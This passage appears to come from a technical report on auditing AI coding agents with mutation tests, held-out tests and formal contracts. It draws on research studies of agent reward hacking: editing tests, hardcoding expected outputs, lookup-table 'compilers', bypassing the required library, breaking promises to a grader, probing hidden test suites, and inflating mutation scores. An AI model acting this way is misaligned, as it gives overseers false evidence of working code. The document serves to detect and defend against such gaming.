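Running an agent's tests on the parent version exposes tests that require the wrong behaviour, regardless of why the agent wrote them. Why it wrote them matters more when it can see how people will judge its work. Premise 5 is that the agent does not shape its work to fit the audit, but it has a reason to do so because it can usually stop once the test suite passes.

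### Mistakes, fitted code and tampering

In code, reward hacking usually means getting tests to pass without meeting the requirement behind them. A faulty patch can also pass by accident. If an agent deletes the repeat check because it looks like clutter, and the tests don't catch the deletion, the agent has made an honest mistake rather than exploited the tests.

An agent can instead fit its code to the tests it sees:

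```
refund(order, amount, key):
    if amount > 100:
        raise an error
    return 30
```

This version passes both original tests, and even the repeated-request test, without recording a single refund.

Tampering means interfering with the tests. The agent might delete the test that refunds 150, or make the function return an object that equals any number, so that a comparison with 30 always succeeds.

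| Problem | How mutants can help | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Survivors of the parent version show which tests to add before the agent starts | Losses that resemble no mutant |
| Fitted code | The added tests can expose it if the agent has not seen them | Mutants of the fitted code make it look well tested |
| Tampering | Weakened tests kill fewer of the parent version's mutants than before | Changes to the mutation tool or its settings |

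Code fitted to the tests looks well tested because each part of it exists to satisfy a test. If a program stores the expected answers, changing any of them makes a test fail, so its mutation score is close to perfect. The object that equals everything lowers the score, because comparisons with it always pass. For example, a mutant that subtracts the refund instead of adding it now survives, although the first test used to kill it.

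### Tests that contradict the task

Any faulty patch might be an honest mistake, which makes deliberate shortcuts hard to count. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by mutating the tests instead of the program. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. In one version of each task, a model changed a single expected answer so that it contradicted the written description. In the other, the model added an assertion that contradicted an existing one. No program can follow the description and pass the tests, so every pass must come from a shortcut.

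The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where one expected answer in the tests had been changed, and 54% of those with contradictory assertions. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems changed in the first way. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for the exact inputs tested. A few solutions counted how often a test had called a function, so that they could return different outputs for the same input.

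More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

An audit can create an impossible task by accident. Suppose the shop decides to allow goodwill payments above the purchase price, but nobody removes the old test that refunds 150. No correct patch can pass that test, and an agent that has to produce a passing suite may add a special case for 150 unless it has a way to report the conflict. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

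Measurements on 2026 models use different tasks, so they cannot be combined into a single rate. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five agent benchmarks and found that, among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, confirmed violations generally rose from one release to the next. The paper presents this as a description of those runs, not a property of the models, because the rates also depend on how many opportunities for violations each task leaves.

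*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) also found that whether agents hack depends largely on the task. Its agents had to train models, and none hacked when the target was a mathematics contest, but auditors flagged most runs when it was a function-calling benchmark. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances of hacking per run, and the two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers mostly older models, hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

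### The gap between visible and held-out tests

Ordinary tasks are possible, so fitted code has to show up in some other way. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used held-out tests, which the agent never sees while it works. Their agents built 30 programs from written specifications, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The specification already requires these combinations. The measure is

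reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but the gaps varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. However, size predicts the gap only weakly, with an R² of 0.21.

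In the most blatant case, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own program looked up each input in the table and returned the stored output without compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it kept the table. Selecting versions this way can favour code fitted to the tests even if the agent usually works honestly.

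Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but much of it probably reflects inability. Combining features is harder than building them separately, so an honest programmer with limited skill would also do worse on the held-out tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as expected if skill were the main problem. In ImpossibleBench, however, where a model can succeed only by taking a shortcut, stronger models generally took it more often.

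When the researchers added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database task, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks. They also inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, an agent had built features that worked separately but shared no information.

SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using the benchmark's tests. The compiler had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Nobody had gamed the tests, but the suite used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs, so it never exercised the missing checks.

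The gap is therefore better understood as a measure of how much passing the visible tests overstates a program's quality. An audit can use it this way without knowing the agent's motives, since a duplicate refund costs the shop the same whatever those motives were.

### What agents build when they can run the tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) kept the task fixed and changed what the agent could see. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. A working original served as the specification, and 222 tests compared the new version with it. They ran the agent three times under each of three conditions with both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, for 18 runs in total.

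| What the agent could do | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 148 to 189 | 0 of 6 |
| Run the tests, with a warning that they were not the goal | 221 or 222 in five runs, 161 in one | 2 of 6 |
| Run the tests, without that warning | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

Agents with access to the test suite saw the names of the tests and which ones failed, but not the test code. The tests ran against a demonstration page, because a library needs a program to display it. In seven of the eleven runs that used the tests, the agent put some of the required behaviour directly into that page, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. The run that scored 161 had access but never ran the suite, and its library was genuine.

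To confirm that parts of a library were unused, Ma and colleagues emptied the relevant methods and reran the tests. All 29 column-resizing tests still passed with one of GPT-5.5's libraries, while the same change to a library that the page did use broke 12 of the 29. The emptied code is in effect a deletion mutant, and the mutant survived in all twelve cases where the library contained unused code for a behaviour. Mutants could not reveal the eight cases where the library code was missing, because there was nothing to delete. In one run, the agent reported a finished component with all its features, but it had written a single 1,758-line file and no library.

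The researchers do not call this reward hacking, because the tests were fair and a correct library would have passed them all. In this small study of one task, access to the tests made the behaviour they covered nearly perfect and drew effort away from everything else. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access and none in the six runs with it. A team that gives an agent a hardened suite should therefore not assume the agent will also look for gaps in it.

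### Whether training teaches models to please a grader

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do the task well, or to work out what will score highly. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated reward-seeking from following developers' wishes by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. A model that cares only about its developers' wishes should follow the leadership in both cases.

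The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needed to complete a coding task. The version saved late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

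Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the late version was also more inclined to follow the grader on harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use. The increase was smaller and less certain on ordinary programming exercises that agents solved with tools. The models are old, and released models also receive safety training, so these figures do not predict how often a current agent would game an audit. But they support the view that training can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it believes the grader will reward.

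The concern for an audit is that an agent will preserve unstated behaviour only when it expects someone to check. Reading the agent's reasoning may not show whether it is doing this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished easier-to-hack environments from others, and that its unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training.

### When the mutation score becomes the target

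Suppose the shop tells its agent to raise the refund suite's mutation score to 80%. The agent could do this by writing good new tests, but also in several ways that wouldn't protect anyone from bugs.

The agent could run its own rewrite and copy the outputs into assertions, as in the earlier test that required a double payment. It could also write a test that reads the source code and fails if any character differs from the original. That test kills every mutant, including the harmless swap of lines 5 and 6. It also fails on every legitimate edit, so the team would soon either ignore it or keep updating it.

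Mutation tools commonly let programmers exclude code from mutation, such as logging code. If an agent excludes lines 1, 2 and 5 of the refund function, two surviving mutants are no longer counted and the score rises from 43% to 60% without any new tests. Deleting those lines has the same effect on the score. An agent that deletes code because it is hard to test resembles the agents in Wynter's study that deleted features to clear a complaint, except that here the deletion raises the score.

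Some of these tricks leave evidence, though copied assertions do not. An auditor can include a few mutants known to be equivalent, such as the swap, and any test that kills one must be checking something other than behaviour. The auditor can also quickly read through a list of excluded lines.

### Training test writers on mutants

Researchers have already made mutation scores a training target. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, trained a small model to write tests one at a time, rewarding each test for the mutants that it was the first to kill:

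reward for killing = total weight of the mutants this test kills and no earlier test killed

A test that kills no new mutants receives a penalty that grows with the length of the suite. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python functions, the model's tests killed 46% of mutants before training and 74% after, with about a fifth fewer tests.

In *Ockhamareto*, Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) had a model write the whole test suite at once and added a bonus for suites that no rival suite beat on both quality and number of tests. On a set of functions from real Python projects, its tests killed 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.6 tests. A version of MIST-RL built on the same base model killed 31.3% with 4.7.

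Both teams designed their rewards to discourage gaming, but neither measured how much occurred. Zhu and colleagues capped the bonus for well-formed assertions so that the model could not keep increasing its reward by adding more of them. Huang and colleagues did not reward coverage, because a model could get that reward with assertions that only check that a function returned something.

*Ockhamareto* provides indirect evidence on this question. On programming-contest problems, where tests were scored on real faulty submissions instead of mutants, Ockhamareto caught 44.6% of the submissions, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL. The model had therefore learned more than how to kill one tool's mutants. However, on four of the five benchmarks, a smaller share of its tests than of MIST-RL's passed on the correct program. As the trained models grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, their mutation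 score rose from 49.9% to 61.0%, while the share of tests that passed on the correct program fell from 68.8% to 60.1%. The mutation score counted for 80% of the basic quality reward and correctness for 20%, so this may be a simple trade-off and not gaming, but it shows that a heavy emphasis on killing mutants can make tests less likely to be correct.

Two features of these rewards would cause problems in an audit for silent removals. MIST-RL's mutation operators change calculations, comparisons and constants but never delete a statement, so the model gets no reward for writing a test that detects the missing line 5. The reward also penalises any test that fails on the code it is given. That makes sense in training, where the code is a correct reference solution, but it would penalise the repeated-request test, which correctly fails on the agent's refund rewrite.

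### Putting the audit out of the agent's reach

The simplest protection against tampering is to run the original test files instead of the agent's copies. When Zhong and colleagues undid the agents' edits to tests before scoring, the agents solved ordinary tasks about as well as before and could no longer pass by rewriting a test. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on such edits, but agents could still write special cases for the tests. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that SWE-bench runs its tests on the repository an agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls. Such an agent can also change a mutation tool's settings and exclusion list if they are stored with the code, so the auditor should keep separate copies.

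Making the mutants from the parent version, as an audit for removed behaviour must do anyway, also takes away any benefit from deleting code.

Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating in ImpossibleBench, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, since honest agents use visible tests to work out what to build. A team can show the agent some tests and hide others, but this works only while the agent learns little about the hidden ones. The agents in Ma and colleagues' study needed only the test names and results to pass nearly all 222 tests. Højmark and colleagues report that when the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

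A team could hold back mutants in the same way. The test writer would see the survivors from one group, and the auditor would score the finished suite on another:

mutation gap = score on the mutants shown − score on the mutants held out

A large gap would suggest that the tests were written narrowly for the mutants shown. Dividing the mutants at random would hide much of this, because one test often kills many related mutants. The repeated-request test kills both the mutant with the check in line 1 disabled and the one without line 5, so showing one and holding back the other reveals little. The version that remembers only the latest key would make a better held-out mutant, since the simple test does not kill it. Neither *MIST-RL* nor *Ockhamareto* reports such a gap, so it is not yet clear how well it would expose gaming.

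### An auditor independent of the builder

All these measures are easier to apply if the agent that builds the software does not also audit it. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose a separate verifier that never receives the builder's conversation or tests and that the builder cannot start or stop. The verifier's success must not depend on the builder's, since a verifier rewarded for approving releases has the same incentive as the builder. When it finds a fault, it reports the input, what happened and which guarantee failed, but not the test.

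If the report describes a refund of 30 sent twice with key A, an agent could still add a special case for exactly that. The auditor can guard against this by repeating the check with different amounts and keys.

Sion and April tested the arrangement on three small services, each with a written specification and 14 to 17 planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The same model then acted as verifier in a fresh conversation, writing tests first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. On average, the builder's tests detected 85% of the planted faults and the verifier's detected 95%. The verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often.

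One of the planted faults is similar to the refund example. A service that handled documents and payments had to recognise a repeated payment by a key tied to the user. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested what happens when the user logs in again. The fault tied the key to a single login session instead, and it passed all the builder's tests. The verifier detected it in some runs.

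GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, detected 85%, no better than the builder. The comparison used only one pair of models, so it does not show that using a different model is useless in general. It does suggest that a fresh start matters more than using a model from a different company.

The study supports independence as a remedy for incomplete tests more than for reward hacking, because the builder never tried to game the tests. All its final programs passed the hidden tests. The services were also small and had precise written specifications. An auditor of existing code would often have to give the verifier the parent version of the code instead of a specification.

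Independence also caused false alarms. If the verifier's tests had been used as an automatic gate, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. The main cause was a bug in the researchers' software that made some valid tests fail on every program. Fixing it reduced the count to 8. In one run, the builder had noticed the problem and refused to change its correct code. An auditor should read such objections, but a person or another agent has to judge them because a builder can also object to a correct test.

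### Judging premise 5

Premise 5 is an unsafe assumption about how agents behave. Agents have edited tests, stored expected answers and implemented only the behavior that tests checked, and training may reinforce this behavior. How often this happens in routine maintenance is uncertain, because the highest rates come from tasks designed to be impossible or from older models.

The audit's design can make the premise partly true. Using the original test files, settings the agent cannot edit and mutants of the parent version guards against most tampering and against scores that rise because code was removed. Hidden tests with new inputs expose most code that was fitted to the visible tests. An independent auditor can also write tests after reading the finished patch, as TestJack does, so the agent cannot have fitted its code to them.

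None of this helps when an agent neglects behaviour that no hidden or visible test covers. An agent that drops the repeat check produces the same patch whether it did so on purpose or by accident, and that patch passes unless a test sends the same key twice.

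## Writing invariants down and testing them with mutants

A repeated request must never pay again, whatever its key or amount, but a test that sends the same key twice tries only one key and one amount. A team can write the full rule into the program itself. An agent that removes the protection then has to break the rule or delete it, and a reviewer can see the deletion in the patch.

### Two contracts for the refund function

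A contract is a set of conditions attached to a function. Preconditions must hold before a call, postconditions when the function returns, and invariants throughout. A program can check these conditions as it runs and stop when one fails, but this only covers inputs that occur. A verifier, a tool that checks mathematical proofs about code, can show that a function meets its contract on every input its preconditions allow.

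A postcondition that caps the total refund might be:

```
after refund(order, amount, key):
    order.refunded is at most order.paid
```

The agent's rewrite meets this cap even when it pays a request for 30 twice. A once-only postcondition forbids the double payment:

```
after refund(order, amount, key):
    if key was in order.seen before the call:
        order.refunded has not changed
    otherwise:
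        order.refunded has risen by amount
    order.seen holds all its earlier keys, and key
```

The table shows what a verifier would conclude about four versions of the function.

| Version | Cap | Once-only without its last line | Once-only in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent version | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
| Agent's rewrite | Meets it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Mutant without line 5 | Meets it | Meets it | Breaks it |
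| Version that remembers only the latest key | Meets it | Meets it | Breaks it |

The last line is easy to forget. Without it, the mutant that never stores a key meets the contract, because it would handle a stored key correctly if one existed. The full contract also rules out the version that keeps only the latest key, a bug the simple repeated-request test missed.

Checking the full contract at run time would also strengthen the shop's original tests. The agent's rewrite stores no key, so it violates the contract's last line on the first refund, and the old test that refunds 30 would fail.

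Even the full contract can miss mutants that wrongly raise errors, because a postcondition applies only when the function returns normally. For example, a mutant that raises an error on a refund of exactly the remaining amount doesn't violate the postcondition. To catch it, the contract also needs a rule for when errors are allowed.

### Proofs of too little

A proof shows that code meets its specification, so it offers little protection against anything the specification leaves out. The specification of IronFleet, a distributed system with a machine-checked proof, had a gap much like the one in the cap. It never required the code to handle each request exactly once, although the code did. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers disabled the protection against duplicate requests with a small patch, and the patched program still passed verification. In *IronSpec*,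 Goldweber, Yu and colleagues describe a verified financial contract on a blockchain that allowed double spending because part of its specification had no effect. They themselves found ten specification bugs in six verified systems.

Mutants can expose such gaps. A tool changes the code but not the specification, then runs the verifier to check whether the mutant still meets the specification. If it does, either the mutant is equivalent to the original or the specification does not constrain the behaviour that changed.

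*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents such a tool for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The tool has 40 mutation operators, of which 30 came from tools for other languages and 10 were derived from past bug fixes in Dafny projects. Across 794 programs, the specifications killed 82% of the mutants on average. The researchers then examined by hand 284 surviving mutants in 24 files. Of these, 157 were equivalent, 50 were unclear, and 77 exposed weaknesses in five specifications.

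One of the five weak specifications is for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It requires every returned element to be in both lists, but doesn't require every shared element to be returned. Deleting the block that collects the elements makes the function always return an empty list, and it still passes verification. A language model wrote this program and three of the other four.

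Researchers were already scoring model-written contracts in a similar way by 2024. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) describes an earlier method by Endres and colleagues that measures how many faulty versions of a program a postcondition rejects. Lahiri mutated the expected answers instead of the code. One test for the shared-elements function expects 4 and 5, but the specification also accepted either number alone. The specification scored 0.6, although human reviewers had labelled it strong.

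A mutant can be killed for reasons unrelated to the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example in which an empty specification, which allows any result, scores 0.09 on a mutant-based measure because the verifier fails to prove an unrelated range check in one mutant. Such kills should count for as little as the crashes that inflate ordinary mutation scores.

### Separating weak specifications from equivalent mutants

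More than half of the surviving mutants that Amaral and colleagues examined were equivalent to the original code. Silva and colleagues deal with this by looking for an input on which the original and a surviving mutant give different results. If both versions pass verification, such an input shows that the specification allows two behaviours, and anyone can check this by running both versions on it.

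In one example, a function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. The specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A mutant that always returns 0 therefore passes verification, even though the original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

The tool shows that a specification is strong by proving that any two results the specification allows for the same input must be equal. Of 3,910 methods from two collections, 3,323 had weak specifications by this standard. A model had labelled the specifications in one collection "strong" or "weak", and in that collection's single-method files, the tool found 70.2% of those labelled strong to be weak. Human labels in the other collection were far more reliable, differing from the tool's in 20 of 218 cases.

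These figures don't measure how often dangerous gaps occur. A specification that deliberately leaves the order of results open counts as weak, even if nobody cares about the order. A strong specification can also be wrong, just as a strong test can.

### Correct but incomplete postconditions

Most software has no proof of correctness, but it can still check postconditions at run time. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) asked models to write postconditions for 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. A set of postconditions is correct if the original method never violates it during the project's tests. It is complete if it is correct and every mutant of the method violates it. Each method has about 24 mutants on average.

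| Model | Correct on one attempt | Complete on one attempt | At least one of five attempts complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 29.2% |

Claude wrote correct postconditions more often, but only a third of them were complete. Many of the incorrect ones misused the contract language. A short guide to the language's grammar raised the share of Claude's postconditions that were correct to 81.4%, but raised the share that were complete to only 28.3%. Both models are more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

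Zhang and Zhai also inspected 50 cases in which correct postconditions failed to detect a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the returned value too loosely, for instance by checking only its type or a broad range. In another 16%, they didn't check a change to an object's stored data. Postconditions for the refund function would have this second gap if they didn't require it to store each key.

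The benchmark probably understates the difficulty for silent removals. Zhang and Zhai kept only mutants that the project's own tests detect, but a silent removal, by definition, passes those tests. A postcondition could therefore count as complete without covering a safeguard that no test exercises.

### An outsider's mutants

Run-time invariants also need inputs that trigger them. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (Xu and Tao, 2026) studies this in software that displays conversations with AI agents. The software rebuilds each conversation from messages that may arrive twice, late or out of order. Xu and Tao wrote a correct version and eleven checks, each pairing an invariant with a fixed sequence of messages.

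The usual way to validate such a suite is to confirm that it accepts a correct program and rejects a broken one. In this suite, the correct version passed all eleven checks, and a version with six built-in defects failed eight. But a mutant whose only defect was missing duplicate detection also passed all eleven.

Two of the checks were supposed to cover duplicates, but their repeated messages carried sequence numbers, so a separate guard rejected them as out of date. Even without that guard, storing the same message twice under the same identifier would have changed nothing. Xu and Tao added a twelfth check that repeats a text fragment with no sequence number, which makes a duplicate visible.

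They then froze the suite and asked an outsider to specify ten more mutants. This person had read a description of the system and the titles of the checks, but had not seen the message sequences. The suite killed five of the ten.

Three of the survivors behaved exactly like the correct program on every sequence in the suite, so no stronger invariant could have caught them without new inputs. One ignored capitalization in session names, and no sequence contained two names that differed only in capitalization. The other two survivors corrupted internal data that the checks didn't cover. One of these stored only the most recent message identifier, the same fault as the refund function that stores only the latest key.

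Xu and Tao added five sequences, reused the existing invariants, and killed all ten mutants. They present this as a repair rather than a new score because they designed the sequences after studying the mutants that had survived.

People who write both the checks and the mutants tend to overlook the same cases in both. Each of Xu and Tao's own single-fault mutants failed only checks in the category it was meant to test, which made the suite look well organised. Of the outsider's ten mutants, five failed no checks, and some of the others failed checks in unrelated categories. An auditor should therefore get some mutants from a person or agent who has not seen the test inputs. The result does not estimate how often the suite would catch ordinary faults, because the outsider was trying to defeat it and the software was built for the study.

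### Who would write the contracts

Traditionally, specialists write the invariants down. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes how Amazon Web Services spent four years using Dafny to build a new engine that decides who may access what. The new engine had to behave like its predecessor, so the project resembles an audit that treats the parent version as the standard. Few teams could devote that much time and expertise to ordinary code.

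Experts also leave things out of specifications. In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu studied two systems whose specifications were written by dedicated teams of experts, and confirmed 13 blind spots in one and 21 in the other. They used existing tests to judge whether each gap was deliberate. If a mutant meets the specification but fails a test, someone evidently cared about the behaviour, so the specification probably omits it by mistake. This method works only for behaviour that has a test.

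Coding agents could make specifications much less work to write. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 85.0% of the tasks on its own. When it also had to write a formal specification and verify code against it, it solved 83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verifier. When it was given a correct specification, it solved 94.0% to 96.2%.

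The model's own specifications passed an audit by other AI agents only 56% of the time. The most common fault, present in 42.5% of them, was covering only some of the required behaviour. The parts they covered were usually right. An agent that overlooks repeated requests when editing the refund function would probably overlook them in its specification too.

A separate agent can write the specification without seeing the tests. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses this separation to find tests that contradict a task before a coding agent starts work. One agent turns the task description into a formal specification, with the existing code as context, and another translates the tests. A proof checker then checks whether the specification fails a test. On tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the system detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts and proved up to 51.1%.

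In one of those tasks, the description asked for a defence against hijacked login sessions, but a coding agent removed it because a corrupted test required the removal. SpecGuard is designed to expose such a contradiction in advance. It could also catch an obsolete test of the refund limit after the shop decides to allow goodwill payments. But the proof covers only the translated versions of the task and the tests. The researchers audited 60 proofs by hand and found that 52 had faithful translations. And if the task description never mentions repeated keys, the specification writer has no reason to include them, unless the writer infers the rule from the code.

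### Keeping invariants beside the code

A written invariant can help reviewers as well as tools, although the direct evidence is thin. In *Steerability via constraints*, Winninger (2026) planted eleven backdoors in a Python program of about 500 lines and had a small AI model review it one function at a time. Three of the backdoors broke invariants that applied across the program. The reviewer caught all three when the invariants were in the explanatory text at the top of each file, but none when they were in a central document.

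The version with local invariants also had stricter types and automatic checks, so the location of the invariants may not be the whole cause. With a tool for looking up documentation, the reviewer caught two of the three even when the invariants were in the central document. An earlier version of the review instructions produced the opposite overall result, and no human reviewers took part. Keeping an invariant next to the code is still sensible, because an agent editing the file will probably read it.

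### What contracts change about premises 1 and 4

Contracts extend premise 1, which limits the requirements that matter to behaviours a test can check. While line 3 still works, no test can detect that the redundant check on the total refunded has been deleted. But if the cap is written as a contract, a verifier will reject a later change that breaks line 3, even if the redundant check is gone. Contracts of this kind don't cover speed or the arrangement of code. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues extended their method to 266 larger tasks, they could not express 22 of them, mostly because the patches only renamed or moved code.

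Premise 4, that the tests state what people want, is also a problem for contracts, which may not state it either. A contract inferred from the agent's rewrite could require double payment, just as a copied test answer can, so it too should come from the parent version. But people can check a contract more easily than a long list of expected values. A shop owner who cannot read the code can still judge whether "a repeated request never pays again" is right, and the surviving mutants show whether the formal contract matches that sentence.

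## Costs in computing and in human attention

A shop owner can judge one written rule in seconds, but a full mutation run can produce many thousands of mutants. Someone has to pay for running tests on them, and someone has to decide what the surviving mutants mean. Premise 6 is that the computing bill and the review time both stay small as the code grows.

### The cost of a full run

For a program with M mutants,

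computing time = M × (b + t)

where b is the average time to build a mutant and t is the average time to run the relevant tests on it. As an example, take a project with 20,000 lines that a tool can mutate, a test suite that takes five minutes and a build time close to zero. The number of mutants per line can come from Google. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, found a median of 820 possible mutants per code change there, and 77 when they allowed only one per line. That suggests about ten per line.

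| What the audit runs | Mutants | Test time per mutant | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mutant, whole suite | 200,000 | 5 minutes | 694 days |
| One mutant per line, whole suite | 20,000 | 5 minutes | 69 days |
| One mutant per line, only the tests that reach it | 20,000 | 10 seconds | 56 hours |
| The same, for 200 lines in and around a patch | 200 | 10 seconds | 33 minutes |

The ten seconds and the 200 lines are assumptions, and slow tests can easily make them wrong. In *Incremental mutation testing in the Bitcoin Core*, a developer reports that a weekly run on selected files takes over 30 hours. Compiling the mutants takes little of that time, but some tests take more than a minute each.

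### Fewer tests and fewer mutants

To run only the relevant tests, a tool first records which tests execute which lines. In the refund function, only the test that refunds 150 reaches line 4, so the tool runs only that test on a mutant of line 4.

Testing a random sample of mutants also saves time, but it is better suited to estimating the mutation score than to auditing for lost safeguards, which requires finding particular surviving mutants. A sample of 400 from the 20,000 gives the score to within about five percentage points. But if only two of the 20,000 mutants reveal that the repeat check has no test, each has a 2% chance of being in the sample, and the probability of missing both is 0.98², or about 96%.

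Keeping one mutant per line works better. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) generated all the mutants their rules allowed for lines involved in real bug fixes. They found that tests usually kill either all the mutants on a line or none of them. Line 1 of the refund function is an exception, because the existing tests kill the mutant that treats every request as a repeat but not the one that treats none as a repeat. If the tool keeps only one mutant per line, it should keep the one that deletes or disables something.

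Model-written mutants can also save time, even though each one takes longer to make. Kiele and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took about 30 seconds per mutant on HumanEval, compared with 2.4 seconds for the rule-based mutmut. But a much larger share of the model's mutants exposed a real gap in the tests, so each useful one took 37 seconds, compared with 54 for mutmut. These figures don't include the fee for using the model.

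### Mutating only the changed code

Mutating only the code that a patch affects saves the most in everyday use. In *Mutation testing* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks recommends trying the technique and limiting runs to chosen packages or recent changes.

A common version of this idea, used at Google, mutates only the lines that a change adds or modifies, so it misses silent removals. The agent's refund rewrite deletes three lines and adds none, so Google's system would make no mutants of it and raise no warning. An auditor should instead mutate the lines in the parent version that the patch deletes or replaces. For the refund function, this produces the two mutants that matter, one with the repeat check disabled and one without line 5.

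The code that depends on those lines needs attention too. If an agent changes how an order stores its keys, a report that counts repeated requests may break even though nobody edited it. But widening the scope quickly adds mutants. Charoosaei and colleagues mutated every function that a pull request modified, plus the other methods of any class it changed, and got about 420 mutants per pull request.

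The amount of computing also depends on how widely the program uses the changed code. At Google, a change to a core library can require running millions of tests. When Petrović and colleagues collected 1,765 serious bugs to study, they had to drop 222 because too many groups of tests depended on the code involved.

### Google's experience with reviewers

Google has used mutation testing since 2014, and its papers are still the fullest account of how developers respond to mutants. During code review, its system shows the author and reviewers of a change up to seven surviving mutants per changed file. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask for a test, and anyone involved can click "Not useful".

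At first, developers considered 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive. Some were equivalent to the original code, and others could be caught only by tests not worth writing, such as a check on how much memory a list reserves. Petrović and colleagues added more than a hundred rules for skipping code that produces such mutants. The median number of mutants per change fell from 77 to 7, and the share that developers rated productive eventually rose to 89%. However, developers rated only about 3% of the 2.1 million mutants they saw, so the 89% is weak evidence about the rest.

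One of these rules would be dangerous in an audit. It skips code that looks up a key in a table and returns any stored value, on the grounds that this is a cache and removing it only makes the program slower. Payment systems often use the same pattern to protect against repeated requests, storing the answer for each key and returning it when the key comes back. The rule would hide the mutant that shows this protection has no test.

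The mutants seemed to improve testing. In a long-term study, Petrović and colleagues found that the more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed along with it, and the fewer new mutants survived. Files with only coverage reports showed no such increase in test changes. The study did not assign projects at random, so other differences between them may have contributed.

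The same study looked back at 1,502 high-priority bugs. For 70% of them, the faulty code had a mutant that survived the existing tests but was killed by the tests added with the fix. Most of those mutants came from deleting statements or blocks. Developers might not have seen these mutants in practice, because the experiment generated many mutants per line and the everyday system generates one.

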